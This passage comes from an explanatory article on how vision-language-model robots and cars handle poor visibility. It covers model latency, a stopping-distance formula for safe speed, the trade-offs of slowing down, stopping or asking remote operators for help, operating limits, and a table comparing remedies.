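The VLM's answers take time and have to be right. GPT-4o took two seconds per image, and Moondream2, a smaller model, took 0.7 seconds. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 17.5 metres in 0.7 seconds. This delay is acceptable for conditions that last for minutes, such as night, but not for sudden glare at a tunnel exit. When SmolVLM, another small model, answered the questions, the score at dawn and dusk fell to 30.2%, below that of the best method without questions.

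### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

When no sensor supplies the evidence a robot needs, the robot can still reduce the harm, but it first has to recognise that visibility is poor. The ObsDriveBench results and the Tesla crashes suggest that models do this unreliably.

For some conditions, simple measurements may work better than the model's answer. A camera at its longest exposure and highest gain is short of light, and a visibility sensor can measure fog directly. SALT compares image features from one plan to the next and reacts to an unusually large change. Such a check could also slow the robot down, but it would probably miss fog that was there when the robot started.

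Speed should depend on the distance at which the system reliably detects obstacles. If that distance is d, the reaction time is τ and the braking deceleration is a, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = a · (√(τ² + 2d/a) − τ)

A car with a reaction time of one second and braking of 6 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from about 19 metres per second, or 69 kilometres per hour. If a stopped car is visible through fog at 50 metres but the model detects it only at 25, the safe speed falls to about 44 kilometres per hour, so a speed limit based on visibility alone would be too high. Better training could raise the safe speed, but only up to the 69 kilometres per hour that the fog allows.

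A robot that slows down can also gather more information, because it gets closer before it has to decide. Stopping gives it more time but doesn't clear the view if the fog persists.

Excessive caution also creates risks. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and users may switch off a system that raises too many alarms. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a one-minute stop, the car should stop when doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. But someone may be standing behind any parked van, so a car that had to be certain the way was clear could never drive down an ordinary street. Passing the van slowly adds a few seconds but makes a collision less likely and less severe.

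Asking a person for help is limited by the operator's time and by the quality of the image. If one remote operator supervises 50 robots and each request takes 30 seconds, one request per robot per hour takes up 25 minutes of the operator's time. Four requests per robot per hour would take 100 minutes, more than the operator has. The operator also sees the same poor image as the model. In Park and colleagues' tests with very dark pictures, people scored lower than GPT-4o. An operator can help more when the model has misread a usable image, or when the operator has access to another camera.

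Operators can also limit in advance where and when a robot may work. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A rule such as "no deliveries when visibility is below 50 metres" requires measuring visibility but no new training data. The delivery robot that spends one hour in 200 in fog would lose about 44 hours a year if it were banned from driving in fog, and about half of all its hours if it were banned from driving at night. Operating limits are therefore more practical for rare conditions than for common ones, for which it is also easier to record more data.

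### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Closes a coverage gap? | Makes up for information loss? | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording in the missing condition | Yes | No | Slow for rare conditions |
| Generating images | Partly | No | Recorded actions and answers may no longer fit |
| RobustVLA | For disturbances used in training | No | Assumes that the right action stays the same |
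| StableVLA | Partly | No | Helped in the strongest fog on LIBERO but not on CALVIN |
| SALT | Partly | Briefly, through the earlier plan | Needs a clear start, and the robot has to wait |
| Restoring the camera image | Partly | No | Can remove or invent objects |
| Adding a sensor | If its readings change little in that condition | Yes, if it works in that condition | Hardware and training data for the new sensor |
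| Slowing down | No, but reduces the harm | Partly, by letting the robot get closer | Longer journeys |
| Stopping or restricting operation | No, but avoids the harm | No, but avoids the harm | Lost service, and stopping can be dangerous in traffic |
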